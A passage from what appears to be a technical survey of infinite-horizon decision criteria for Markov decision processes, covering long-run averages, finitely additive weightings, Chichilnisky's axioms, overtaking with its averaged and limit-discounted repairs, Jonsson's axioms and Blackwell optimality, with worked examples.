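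Irreversible moves can also make the gain jump when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose that at each step on the empty site the agent builds the large plant with probability p and otherwise waits. If p is above 0, however small, the agent will almost surely build eventually, so its gain is 2, but at p = 0 its gain is 0. Lee and Ryu, whose learning algorithms change a policy gradually, avoid such jumps by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability.

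### What the average ignores

A reward of 0 for a million steps and 1 forever after has the same gain as a reward of 1 from the start. The average is 0.5 after two million steps and 0.999 after a billion, and its limit is 1. Even a loss that grows without limit can leave the gain unchanged. A stream with 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, … and 1 at every other step has lost 1,000 by step one million, and its total loss keeps growing without limit, but its gain is still 1.

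A finite delay therefore doesn't change an agent's gain. "Wait a million steps, then build the large plant" has a gain of 2, the same as building at once. After those million steps, waiting another million still gives a gain of 2. An agent that breaks these ties in favour of waiting never builds and ends up with a gain of 0, even though it never preferred a worse plan to a better one. An agent restricted to deterministic stationary policies has to build now or never, which solves the problem here. But the designer has to impose that restriction, because the criterion doesn't penalise finite delays.

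Nakamura's axioms show what one gets in return for this defect. They apply to complete rankings of bounded streams that have a long-run average:

- Uniform Pareto: a stream that is better at every step by at least some fixed amount is better.
- Finite anonymity: swapping the rewards of finitely many steps makes no difference.
- Continuity: small changes in all the rewards cannot overturn a strict ranking.
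- One-generation additivity: adding the same amount to the same single step of two streams leaves their order unchanged.
- Mean consistency: cut both streams off after T steps and fill the rest of each with its average so far. If one of them is at least as good for every large T, it is at least as good as a whole.

Nakamura proves that ranking streams by their long-run average is the only way to satisfy all five conditions. Anonymity and additivity together imply that moving reward from one step to another makes no difference, so after the cut at step T, the first T steps affect the ranking only through their total. For large T, the stream with the higher long-run average has both the higher total and the better filling, so uniform Pareto ranks it higher. Mean consistency then extends this ranking to the whole streams, and continuity covers the case where the averages are equal.

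Mean consistency does not by itself imply ranking streams by their average, since ranking them by their lowest reward satisfies it too. The main drawback comes from uniform Pareto, which requires one stream to rank above another only if it is better by at least some fixed amount at every step. The stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is better than 0, 0, 0, … at every step, but the gap shrinks toward zero, and the average ranks them as equal. Nakamura accepts this to keep a ranking that is both complete and continuous.

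### Streams without an average

Hutter's reward stream 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, in which each run is twice as long as the one before, has no long-run average. The table gives the average at the end of each run.

| After step | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| Average | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 |

Each new run is longer than all the earlier runs combined, so it always changes the average by a large amount. The average is 1/3 at the end of every run of zeros, while its peaks fall towards 2/3.

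This stream scores 1/3 under the lower limit, but lower limits are not additive. Swapping its 0s and 1s gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, …, which also scores 1/3, while the sum of the two streams is 1, 1, 1, …, which scores 1. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two streams, its expected reward is 1/2 at every step. An agent that takes expectations before the lower limit therefore scores the coin toss at 1/2 and strictly prefers it to either stream, even though it values the two streams equally.

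### Weights that ignore every single step

Mathematicians avoid this problem by assigning weights to sets of steps. Every set gets a weight between 0 and 1, the set of all steps gets 1, and the union of two sets with no steps in common gets the sum of their weights. Each single step has weight 0. This is possible because the weights are only finitely additive, meaning that the addition rule holds for finitely many sets at a time. In an ordinary probability distribution, infinitely many zeros would have to add up to 1, which is impossible. The value of a stream of zeros and ones is the weight of the set of steps at which it has a 1, and the same idea extends to every bounded stream.

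One way to get such a weighting is to decide which horizons count. The doubling stream is worth 1/3 if only the averages after steps 3, 15, 63, … count, and 2/3 if only those after steps 1, 7, 31, … count. Deciding this consistently for all streams requires an ultrafilter, a rule that, for every set of horizons, picks either that set or its complement. The proof that suitable ultrafilters exist relies on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, and gives no explicit example. Neyman adds that most such weightings are not measurable, so a random history may have no expected value under them. The usual remedy is to take the expected reward at each step before applying the weights.

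Neyman's 2023 paper shows that an agent's choices in a finite MDP are not arbitrary, even though the weighting partly is, as long as the weighting satisfies the time value of money principle. Under this principle, one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. Putting all the weight on the even steps violates the principle, since it values 0, 1, 0, 1, … at 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0, … at 0. Neyman proves that a weighting satisfies the principle exactly when it values every stream between the lower and upper limits of its average.

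One stationary policy is therefore optimal for all of them. That policy's average never falls below v in the long run, and no other policy's average stays above v, so a value between the limits cannot rank another policy higher. Two weightings may rank the doubling stream and a steady 0.5 differently. But in any finite MDP where an agent can produce the doubling stream, it can also get a steady average of at least 2/3, so the difference never affects what it should do.

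### A finite problem with no best policy

Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, show what can go wrong without the time value of money principle. In their even-or-odd MDP, which has three states and no randomness, the agent chooses "early" or "late" at every odd step. "Early" gives a reward of 1 at that step and 0 at the next, while "late" gives 0 and then 1.

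Half of the total weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. For the other half, Flesch and colleagues start with a sequence of weightings μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, where μₙ is spread evenly over the multiples of 2ⁿ. They then take a limit point μ* of this sequence, which means that for any finite list of sets and any margin of error, infinitely many of the μₙ match μ* on those sets to within that margin. Under μ*, the even steps have a weight of 1, and so do the multiples of 4, 8 and every higher power of 2, although no step is a multiple of every power of 2.

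To do well on the odd steps, the agent should almost always choose "early". To do well under μ*, it only needs a reward at every multiple of some power of 2, however large. It can get these rewards by choosing "late" just before each multiple.

| Policy | Value on odd steps | Value under μ* | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always early | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always late | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Late once every 4 steps | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
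| Late once every 8 steps | 3/4 | 1 | 7/8 |
| Late once every 1,024 steps | 511/512 | 1 | 1,023/1,024 |

Choosing "late" once every 2ⁿ steps yields 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The agent can get arbitrarily close to 1, so the value of the problem is 1.

No policy, even a randomised one, reaches 1. Suppose one did, and let W be the set of steps at which its expected reward is above 1/2. Since no reward exceeds 1, W would need full weight both on the odd steps and under μ*. The expected rewards at each odd step and the next step add up to 1, so W contains at most one of the two steps.

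If W contains a positive share of the multiples of some 2ⁿ, it misses the odd steps just before the multiples it contains. Those are a positive share of all odd steps, so W's weight on the odd steps is below 1. If W instead contains a zero share of the multiples of every 2ⁿ, its weight is 0 under every μₙ and therefore under μ*. The policy falls short of 1 in both cases. The agent needs to choose "late" with some positive frequency, but there is no smallest positive frequency.

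The weights cause all of the difficulty. Every policy earns 1 in each pair of steps, so all policies have a gain of 1/2, and an agent that maximises gain may follow any of them. The payoffs in the table also violate the time value of money principle, because the running total of "always early" is never lower than any other policy's, yet its payoff is lower than most other policies' payoffs.

Under other weightings of this kind, a best policy exists, but no stationary policy is best. Flesch and colleagues put half the weight on steps 1, 5, 9, … and half on steps 4, 8, 12, …. An agent that alternates between "early" and "late" gets 1, while every stationary policy, including those that randomise, gets 1/2.

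### Weights that survive a shift, and an opponent

Neyman's 2026 paper replaces the time value of money principle with a weaker condition, translation invariance, under which moving a set of steps one step later doesn't change its weight. The even-or-odd weighting isn't translation invariant, because it gives the multiples of 4 a weight of 1/2 and the steps right after them a weight of 1/4. A translation-invariant weighting can still put all its weight on a set of steps whose long-run frequency is zero, as long as the set contains longer and longer unbroken runs.

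Even so, a stationary policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 is optimal under every translation-invariant weighting. The proof uses the bound on total reward over N consecutive steps, which holds wherever those steps begin. No other policy can therefore do better, even if the weighting puts all its weight on certain long runs of steps.

The guarantee can fail when the agent has an opponent. In the Big Match, a game that Blackwell and Ferguson analysed in 1968, Player 2 secretly chooses left or right at each step. Player 1 can carry on, for a reward of 0 against left and 1 against right, or stop, which fixes the reward forever at 1 against left and 0 against right. The game has a value of 1/2 under every weighting that respects the time value of money. Neyman constructs a translation-invariant weighting under which Player 2 can answer any strategy of Player 1 with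 one that keeps the payoff as close to 0 as desired. Player 2 does this by playing long runs of left at the steps that carry the weight. But if Player 2 has to commit first, Player 1 can always get at least 1/2, so the game has no value under this weighting. The guarantee still holds in games where the players move with full information about each other's moves.

### Adding a long-run term to a discounted sum

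The economist Graciela Chichilnisky objected to discounting because it neglects the distant future, and to averaging because it neglects everything else. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) proposed two axioms against these faults, and Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, applied them to natural resources. Both axioms concern bounded streams:

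- No dictatorship of the present. A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some date after which any changes to both streams leave the ranking as it was.
- No dictatorship of the future. A criterion is a dictatorship of the future if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, changes to the early rewards of both, up to any sufficiently late date, leave the ranking as it was.

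Geometric discounting is a dictatorship of the present, meaning that whenever it ranks one reward stream above another, rewards after some finite step can't reverse the ranking. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95, and weights scaled to add up to 1, the steps after step 59 carry less than 5% of the weight. Changing the rewards at those steps moves each stream's discounted value by less than 0.05, so it can't reverse a lead of 0.1. The long-run average is a dictatorship of the future, since no finite number of early rewards affects it.

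Chichilnisky also requires the criterion to be complete and to satisfy strong Pareto. A criterion that meets all these requirements is

W = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + … + φ(r),

where the weights λ are positive and have a finite total. The long-run term φ(r) is a constant multiple of the limit of the rewards if they have one, and a finitely additive weighting extends it to other streams. Chichilnisky proves that every continuous criterion meeting the requirements has this form, provided that the rate of exchange between rewards at two steps does not depend on how large the rewards are.

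The axioms allow the long-run term to be tiny, and they do little to ensure that the middle of the future gets weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the discounted sum gives almost no weight to the years after year 1,000, and the long-run term gives no weight to any finite period. So a billion good years that eventually end would count for hardly more than their first thousand.

The criterion can also leave an agent with no best policy. In another example from Flesch and colleagues, an agent earns 1 per step. It can switch once, earning nothing on that step and 3/2 on every later step. Its criterion gives half the weight to a discounted sum with γ = 1/2 and half to the long run. Switching at step 1 gives a value of 9/8, and switching at step n gives 5/4 − 1/2ⁿ⁺², so each delay increases the value, but never switching gives only 1. This happens because the discounted part is highest if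 the agent never switches, while the long-run part is higher if it switches at some point, no matter when.

With a discount factor above 2/3, the discounted part would favour switching at once and the conflict would disappear, but it would return if the improvement were smaller. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can give up one step's reward for a permanent increase of less than about 1% will want to postpone the switch indefinitely.

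An agent can still settle for a nearly best policy. Neyman's 2023 paper shows that every finite MDP has one for any mixture of a discounted sum and a long-run term, as long as the whole mixture obeys the time value of money principle. (Chichilnisky's axioms do not require this, so they also allow the even-or-odd weighting as a long-run term.) The agent plans carefully until little discounted weight remains, then follows a policy with the best gain. In the switching example, an agent that accepts a loss of 0.001 can switch at step 8.

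This works only if the agent keeps judging streams by the weights it set at the start. Delaying a stream by one step multiplies its discounted part by γ but leaves its long-run term unchanged, so the long run gets relatively more weight as time passes. An agent that instead reapplies the original mixture at every step is not time consistent in general. In the switching example, such an agent always values switching immediately at 1/8 less than the best it could approach by waiting. Switching is therefore never within 0.001 of that best value, and the agent never switches.

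Another solution is to let the discount rate fall over time. In Chichilnisky's model of a renewable resource, a best plan exists if and only if the discount rate falls to zero, and that plan approaches the highest level of welfare that the resource can sustain forever. She adds that a falling rate fits tentative evidence that people discount by 15% a year or more over periods of up to five years but by only about 2% a year over a century.

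Hutter's quadratic weights have the same effect in the switching example, even without a long-run term. Delaying the switch from step k to step k + 1 helps only if 3/2 times the weight of step k + 1 is less than the weight of step k, which is true for k below 4. Steps 4 and 5 are equally good times to switch, and any other time is worse.

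## Overtaking: comparing running totals

Overtaking compares two streams directly by their running totals, instead of reducing each stream to one number as a discounted sum or a long-run average does.

### From bliss to running totals

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts forever and values later enjoyment as much as earlier. Total enjoyment is then infinite under any sensible plan. Ramsey therefore assumed a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and added up the amounts by which each plan falls short of it. The best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall, provided some plan has a finite total.

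The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a short derivation of the resulting rule. Suppose the nation saves z pounds a year and decides to spend one pound more. It then needs an extra 1/z of a year to reach the same wealth, and everything afterwards comes 1/z of a year later. The nation loses 1/z of a year of bliss, minus what it enjoys during the delay. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the marginal utility of money (the enjoyment from the extra pound). Saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money must therefore equal bliss minus present enjoyment. With Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

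The method needs a reference level that good plans reach. On the empty site that level is 2 per step, and the large plant falls short of it by 2 in total. The small plant and waiting forever both fall short by an infinite amount, so the method cannot rank the small plant above waiting.

In the 1960s, von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, and the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and David Gale dropped the reference level and compared plans with each other. For two streams u and v, let the gap after T steps be

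G_T = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T) − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T).

Stream u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of G_T, as T grows, is 0 or more. That is, for any margin, however small, there is a step after which u is never behind by more than that margin. Stream u is strictly better if, in addition, its lead is at least some fixed positive amount at infinitely many steps.

Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, call this version the catching-up criterion and credit it to Gale. Von Weizsäcker's version requires the gap itself, not just its lower limit, to be 0 or more from some step on. The two versions differ on the streams 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, where the first stream's running total is always ahead but its lead shrinks towards zero. Von Weizsäcker's version ranks the first stream higher. The lower-limit version ranks them equal, which seems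 right if timing doesn't matter, since both add up to 1. Work on MDPs mostly uses the lower-limit version, and that is what "overtaking" means below.

### What overtaking notices

If one stream is better than another at a single step and no worse at any other, its running total stays ahead from then on by at least that difference. Overtaking therefore ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, … above 0, 1, 1, 1, …, although both streams have the same long-run average.

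Overtaking also gives an agent a reason not to delay. On the empty site, each step of delay in building the large plant lowers the running total by 2 at every later date, so building at once is best. Similarly, suppose an agent earns 1 per step and can give up one step's reward to earn 0.001 more on every later step. Each step of delay lowers its later running totals by 0.001, so it should switch immediately, even though it takes 1,001 steps to catch up with the total from never switching. A discounted sum with a long-run term added could make the same agent postpone the switch indefinitely.

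Brock (1970), in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion*, derived overtaking from conditions on rankings. Its distinctive condition ties the ranking of infinite plans to the ranking of the same plans cut off after n steps, once n is large. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post from January 2015 that surveys the economic literature, lists four conditions from a later version of this result:

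- Strong Pareto and finite anonymity hold.
- If two streams are identical after some date, adding the same stream to both leaves their order unchanged.
- A stream that is better at every cut-off date is better as a whole.

Any ranking that satisfies all of these conditions must agree with overtaking whenever one stream's running total eventually stays ahead of the other's. It may also rank pairs that overtaking leaves unranked.

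### A choice that overtaking leaves open

*An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022; the published version of the 2020 preprint) adapts an example from *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (Denardo and Miller, 1968). The example is an MDP with three states and no randomness. From the starting state, the first action gives a reward of 2 and leads to state B, and the second gives a reward of c and leads to state C. After that, the agent alternates between B and C whatever it does, getting 0 for each move from B to C and 2 for each move from C to B. Its only choice is between the reward streams 2, 0, 2, 0, … and c, 2, 0, 2, ….

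| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, first stream | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Total, second stream | c | c + 2 | c + 2 | c + 4 | c + 4 | c + 6 |
| Gap | 2 − c | −c | 2 − c | −c | 2 − c | −c |
| Average gap so far | 2 − c | 1 − c | 4/3 − c | 1 − c | 6/5 − c | 1 − c |

If c is 0 or less, the gap is never negative and the first stream is better. If c is 2 or more, the gap is never positive and the second is better. If c is strictly between 0 and 2, the gap is positive after every odd step and negative after every even one. Neither stream is at least as good as the other in that case, so the MDP has no overtaking-optimal policy.

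Tossing a coin to choose between the two actions doesn't help. The gap between the mixed stream and either pure stream is a fraction of the gap between the two pure streams, so it also keeps changing sign.

The unranked range can be much larger than 2, because it grows with the length of the cycle. Suppose the rewards repeat a cycle of a million steps of 2 followed by a million steps of 0, and the second action delays this cycle by a million steps in return for a total reward of C. Overtaking then leaves the two actions unranked for every C between 0 and 2 million.

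The same problem can arise when transitions are random. Jonsson cites an example by Andrzej Nowak and Oscar Vega-Amaya of an ergodic MDP, in which random moves keep taking the agent through all the states. No stationary policy in this MDP is overtaking optimal among stationary policies.

Overtaking-optimal paths exist more often in economists' models because these usually have diminishing returns. *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* proves that, under general convexity assumptions, an overtaking-optimal path exists and optimal paths approach an optimal steady state. Roughly, if returns diminish, staying at a middle level beats alternating between extremes by an amount that grows with every cycle. Good plans therefore converge to a steady level, and the difference between their running totals converges too. An agent in a finite MDP may have no middle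 state to stay in.

### Settling for an unbeaten policy

Under the growth economists' weaker definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better, so both actions in the three-state example are optimal whenever c is between 0 and 2.

This definition restores an optimal policy here, but it gives the agent very little guidance. The agent may take the second action at c = 0.1 and the first at c = 1.9. The definition treats both cases the same as c = 1, where the choice does look close.

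An agent that regards every unranked swap as permissible can also end up with a sure loss. Suppose it holds the stream 1.9, 2, 0, 2, … and can swap it for 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The two are unranked, so it may accept. It may then swap 2, 0, 2, 0, … for 0.1, 2, 0, 2, …, which is also unranked against it. The agent now has its original stream with 1.8 less at the first step. Two more unranked swaps, through 0.2, 0, 2, 0, … to −1.7, 2, 0, 2, …, reduce the first step by another 1.8, and the process can continue without limit.

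The agent would be safe if it saw all the streams at once, because it would never choose one that another available stream beats. It could also remember which streams it has given up and refuse to end with a worse one. But then its choices depend on its history, and the criterion alone no longer determines what it should do.

### Two ways to settle an alternating gap

In 1966 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott proposed averaging the gap over time. Under average overtaking, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of

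(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)/T

is 0 or more. One can think of someone who stops the process at a random step between 1 and T, with every step equally likely, and compares the running totals there. The criterion is what remains as T grows.

In the example in the last row of the table, the average gap is 1 − c after every even step and 1 − c + 1/T after every odd step, so it converges to 1 − c. The first stream is better if c < 1, the second if c > 1, and they are equally good if c = 1.

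The average-overtaking criterion averages running totals rather than rewards, so single steps still count. If two streams differ only by an extra reward of 1 at one step, the gap between their running totals is 1 from then on, and the average gap converges to 1. Denardo and Miller proved Veinott's conjecture that every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal by this criterion.

The other repair, limit-discounted utilitarianism, discounts the differences between the streams and then lets the discount factor γ approach 1. Stream u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of

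(u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + …

is 0 or more. In the example, the differences are 2 − c, −2, 2, −2, …, and their discounted sum is 2/(1 + γ) − c. That comes to 1.053 − c at γ = 0.9 and 1.0005 − c at γ = 0.999, and the limit is again 1 − c.

As γ approaches 1, a discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the gain, and any finite lead disappears because the multiplier shrinks to zero. Without the multiplier, as here, a finite lead still counts. If the gains differ, the discounted difference grows without limit, so the policy with the higher gain is preferred.

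The two repairs agree because Frobenius's theorem, which linked discounted values to averages of rewards, also applies to gaps. Whenever the average gap converges, the discounted difference converges to the same number. Flynn (1976) recalls in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* that Denardo, Miller and Steven Lippman had shown that the two approaches are equivalent in finite MDPs.

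If overtaking ranks one stream above another, neither repair reverses that ranking, but both can turn it into a tie. Jonsson and Voorneveld compare a stream that has a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … and 0 elsewhere with the same stream delayed by one step. The earlier stream's running total is ahead by 1 at each of those steps and level at all others. Overtaking ranks the earlier stream higher because this lead keeps recurring. But the lead recurs less and less often, so the long-run average gap is zero and both repairs rank the streams as equal.

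### The price of a delay

The second stream in Jonsson's example is the first one delayed by one step, with c as compensation. Jonsson and Voorneveld propose a general compensation principle, which says that if a stream has a long-run average, delaying it by one step does not change its value if the agent receives that average in the meantime. The average of 2, 0, 2, 0, … is 1, so the two options tie at c = 1.

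The amount follows from more familiar conditions. Suppose the agent is indifferent between 2, 0, 2, 0, … and c, 2, 0, 2, …. If putting the same reward in front of two streams never changes their order, the agent is also indifferent between c, 2, 0, 2, … and c, c, 2, 0, …. It must then be indifferent between 2, 0, 2, 0, … and c, c, 2, 0, …. These differ only in their first two rewards, so if rewards count equally at every step, 2c must equal 2 + 0, which makes c equal to 1.

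Some economists would rather treat 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … as equally good, because half the entries in each are ones. Putting a 0 in front of both gives 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which must then also be equally good under the rule about common first rewards. By transitivity, 1, 0, 1, 0, … would be no better than 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, even though the first stream is better at step 1 and the two are the same everywhere else. Treating the original streams as equally good therefore requires giving up either strong Pareto or the rule about common first rewards. Limit-discounted utilitarianism keeps both and ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … higher, by 1/2.

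On this view, an agent that delays a stream by one step without compensation loses the stream's long-run average reward. Keynes had measured the loss from delay in much the same way, with bliss as the long-run level. Delaying the large plant loses 2 per step, but delaying a one-off reward loses nothing, because the long-run average of a stream that ends in zeros is 0. If an agent can collect a single reward of 1 at any step and gets 0 at all others, then collecting now and collecting in a million steps are equally good under overtaking and both repairs. Because of such ties, an agent can wait forever, as it can under the long-run average. Blackwell optimality breaks this tie in favour of collecting now, and the tie at c = 1 in favour of the first stream.

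### Why other acceptable rankings choose the same policies

Averaging the gap and discounting it are only two of many conceivable repairs, and another might have recommended a different policy. Jonsson's main theorem largely rules this out. It concerns rankings that satisfy five conditions:

- A stream that is better at some step and no worse at any other is better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
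- Cut both streams off after n steps and fill the rest with zeros. If one is better for every large n, it is at least as good as a whole.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams leaves their order unchanged.
- Adding the same stream to both leaves their order unchanged.

Overtaking and both repairs satisfy all five conditions, while the long-run average fails the first. The third condition is weaker than Brock's because Brock's would not let a stream such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … tie with its delayed copy.

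The last two conditions matter more than they may seem to. For example, a ranking that compares running totals only after even steps violates the fourth condition. In the three-state example, it puts the second stream ahead for every c above 0. If the agent first receives a reward of 2 either way, the steps that were odd become even, and the same ranking puts the first stream ahead for every c below 2. Its best policy at c = 0.5 also differs from that of average overtaking.

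A ranking that adds up the cubes of the rewards violates the fifth condition. It puts 3, 0, 0, … above 2, 2, 0, … (27 against 16), but adding 1 to the second step of both reverses the order (28 against 35). The fifth condition therefore excludes any view on which the value of an extra reward at a step depends on how much the agent already gets at that step. The designer could still build such a view into the rewards, for example by cubing them before applying the criterion.

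The theorem shows that, among the stationary policies of a finite MDP, any policy that is optimal under a ranking satisfying the five conditions is also optimal under average overtaking. Other rankings that satisfy the conditions may have no optimal policy.

If two stationary policies have different gains, the five conditions require the one with the higher gain to rank first, as average overtaking does. If the gains are equal, the gaps G₁, G₂, G₃, … stay bounded, so we can treat them as a reward stream, G. The difference between the two policies' rewards at any step is the gap at that step minus the gap at the previous step, so u − v equals G minus a copy of G delayed by one step. By the fifth condition, u is therefore at least as good as v exactly when G is at least as good as its delayed copy.

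In the example with c = 1.5, the stream G is (0.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5, …). Suppose some ranking puts the first action at least as high as the second. Then G is at least as good as (0, G). By the fourth condition, (0, G) is at least as good as (0, 0, G), so G is also at least as good as (0, 0, G). But these two streams are identical from the third step on, and over the first two steps G totals −1 while (0, 0, G) totals 0. Since moving reward from one step to another makes no difference, G is strictly worse, which is a contradiction. The same argument works whenever the average gap is negative, so a ranking that satisfies the conditions can put u at least as high as v only if the average gap is 0 or more, which is the definition of average overtaking.

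This argument doesn't need the third condition when streams eventually repeat exactly, as they do here. Jonsson uses that condition to handle the fading remainder that a stationary policy's stream may also contain. He shows that the theorem fails if any one of the other four conditions is dropped, but he could not find a ranking that shows the same for the third.

### What the theorem leaves out

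The theorem does not guarantee that a ranking has an optimal policy. Overtaking satisfies all five conditions but has no optimal policy in the three-state example. To get existence, Jonsson adds two requirements. First, the ranking must compare every pair of streams that stationary policies can produce. Second, if every increase in a stream's first reward, however small, would make it at least as good as another stream, it must already be at least as good. The ranking then coincides with average overtaking on those streams. Jonsson concedes that he adds these requirements out of necessity, not for any ethical or economic reason. His more attractive alternative assumes only strong Pareto, the fifth condition and the compensation principle, which together give the same ranking and therefore an optimal stationary policy.

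These results cover stationary policies in finite MDPs. Jonsson leaves open whether the main theorem holds in finite MDPs when policies may depend on the date. The theorem fails in infinite MDPs, where a policy can be optimal under limit-discounted utilitarianism without being optimal under average overtaking.

Jonsson and Voorneveld describe a stream for which average overtaking and limit-discounted utilitarianism give different results. It has a reward of 1 at steps 4, 12, 48, …, a reward of −1 at steps 6, 24, 120, …, and 0 at all other steps, so its running total switches between 0 and 1 at longer and longer intervals. The total is 0 from step k! until just before step 2 × k!, for every k, and 1 otherwise. The average of the running total keeps moving between about 1/2 and 1, while the discounted sum keeps moving between about 3/4 and 1 as γ approaches 1. If the alternative is a single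 immediate reward of r, with r between 1/2 and 3/4, limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks the stream higher and average overtaking does not rank the two. If r is between 3/4 and 1, neither criterion ranks them. No stationary policy in a finite MDP can produce this stream, but an agent that counts steps without limit could.

The theorem also takes expected rewards as given. Under the first condition, a certain reward of 2 is worse than an even chance of 1 or 4, because the gamble's expected reward is 2.5. Jonsson says this is inappropriate for a risk-averse agent. Egregious Energy raises another problem, which none of the five conditions addresses: the expected stream can look good even when every possible outcome is bad.

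### How large an advance?

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a November 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, used an early preprint by Jonsson to argue that limit-discounted utilitarianism may be all that a decision-maker needs in practice. Overtaking leaves obvious pairs of streams unranked, and there is no reason to think these pairs will never come up. Limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks every pair that stationary policies in a finite MDP can produce. The post suggested that finite MDPs may be general enough because a person's brain can probably be in only finitely many states.

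One commenter objected that discounting is standard practice and makes everything beyond an effective horizon irrelevant. The post's author at first accepted the second point, but withdrew the concession after Jonsson correctly explained that the point holds only for a fixed discount factor. For example, an agent with γ = 0.99 would refuse to give up a reward of 1 now for 0.001 at every later step, because the later rewards are worth only 0.099 to it. An agent with any γ above 1/1.001, or about 0.999001, would accept, so the trade is worthwhile in the limit as γ approaches 1.

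The author also hoped someone would extend the result to all computable streams, meaning those a program can generate. In the discussion, one commenter offered a proof that this is impossible. Another participant doubted the proof and asked about it on a mathematics forum. Someone there answered that it was wrong, but gave a different proof that no computable ordering of infinite sequences of integers respects the Pareto principle. Another commenter pointed out that the method relies on the order of the steps, and that a collection of people, unlike a sequence of times, may have no such order.

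The axioms are more of an advance than the criterion. Operations researchers had known since the 1960s that, under both repairs, an optimum exists among stationary policies in finite MDPs. They lacked an argument that a different repair would lead to the same choice, and Jonsson's theorem supplies much of that argument.

The argument from finite brains is weaker, since the state in an MDP has to include the relevant parts of the world as well as the agent. A finite MDP would fit a machine with fixed memory in a bounded environment, but not an agent that keeps acquiring memory and resources. The post also raises the concern that an MDP has fixed rewards, whereas we may discover, for example, that insects are more conscious than we thought. A commenter replied that the state can include the agent's beliefs about the rewards. That works as a modelling device, but an agent that keeps learning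 can usually pass through infinitely many different beliefs, so the MDP is no longer finite.

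## Blackwell optimality: best for every discount factor close enough to 1

Limit-discounted utilitarianism leaves ties that can let an agent wait forever, for example when it can collect a single reward of 1 at any step. In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter criterion. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some discount factor below 1 such that, at that discount factor and every larger one below 1, the policy has the highest discounted value from every starting state.

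Collecting the reward now is worth 1, and collecting it a million steps later is worth γ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the limit criterion ranks the two equally. But the difference is positive at every γ below 1, so a Blackwell optimal policy collects now. On the empty site, the large plant is Blackwell optimal because it has the highest value for every γ above 1/2.

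### Why one policy stays best

Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the argument in steps:

1. For any fixed γ, some deterministic stationary policy is best, and there are only finitely many of these. With k actions in each of n states, there are kⁿ.
2. The value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of the n states solve n linear equations, each of the form "value = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state". Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, gives each value as a ratio of two determinants, and both determinants are polynomials in γ.
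3. The difference between two such values is again a ratio of polynomials. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots. Two policies therefore either have the same value at every γ or have equal values at only finitely many γ.
4. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, there is a last crossing below 1. No two policies change places after it, so a policy that is best just beyond the last crossing stays best up to 1.

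Suppose the agent on the empty site could also build a huge plant, which gives 0 for three steps and 3 at every later step. The small, large and huge plants are worth 1/(1 − γ), 2γ/(1 − γ) and 3γ³/(1 − γ). The small plant is best up to γ = 1/2, the large one from there to about 0.816, and the huge one beyond that. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Richard Smallwood with showing in 1966 that, for any finite MDP, the range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. Blackwell optimality selects the policy that is best in the interval closest to 1.

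In a finite MDP, this criterion passes all five tests. The argument above shows that it can compare any two stationary policies and that a best one exists. As under ordinary discounting, a higher reward at any single step counts and plans are time consistent. The agent also does not delay a reward when waiting gains nothing, for the same reason as in the single-reward example.

Blackwell optimality gives up finite anonymity. It ranks the stream 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, …, so the agent prefers earlier rewards, but never by enough to outweigh a difference in total reward, however small.

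### Gain first, then bias, then further terms

How does a criterion made only of discounted values end up caring about the long run? Blackwell found that the value of a stationary policy splits into parts:

V = gain/(1 − γ) + bias + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

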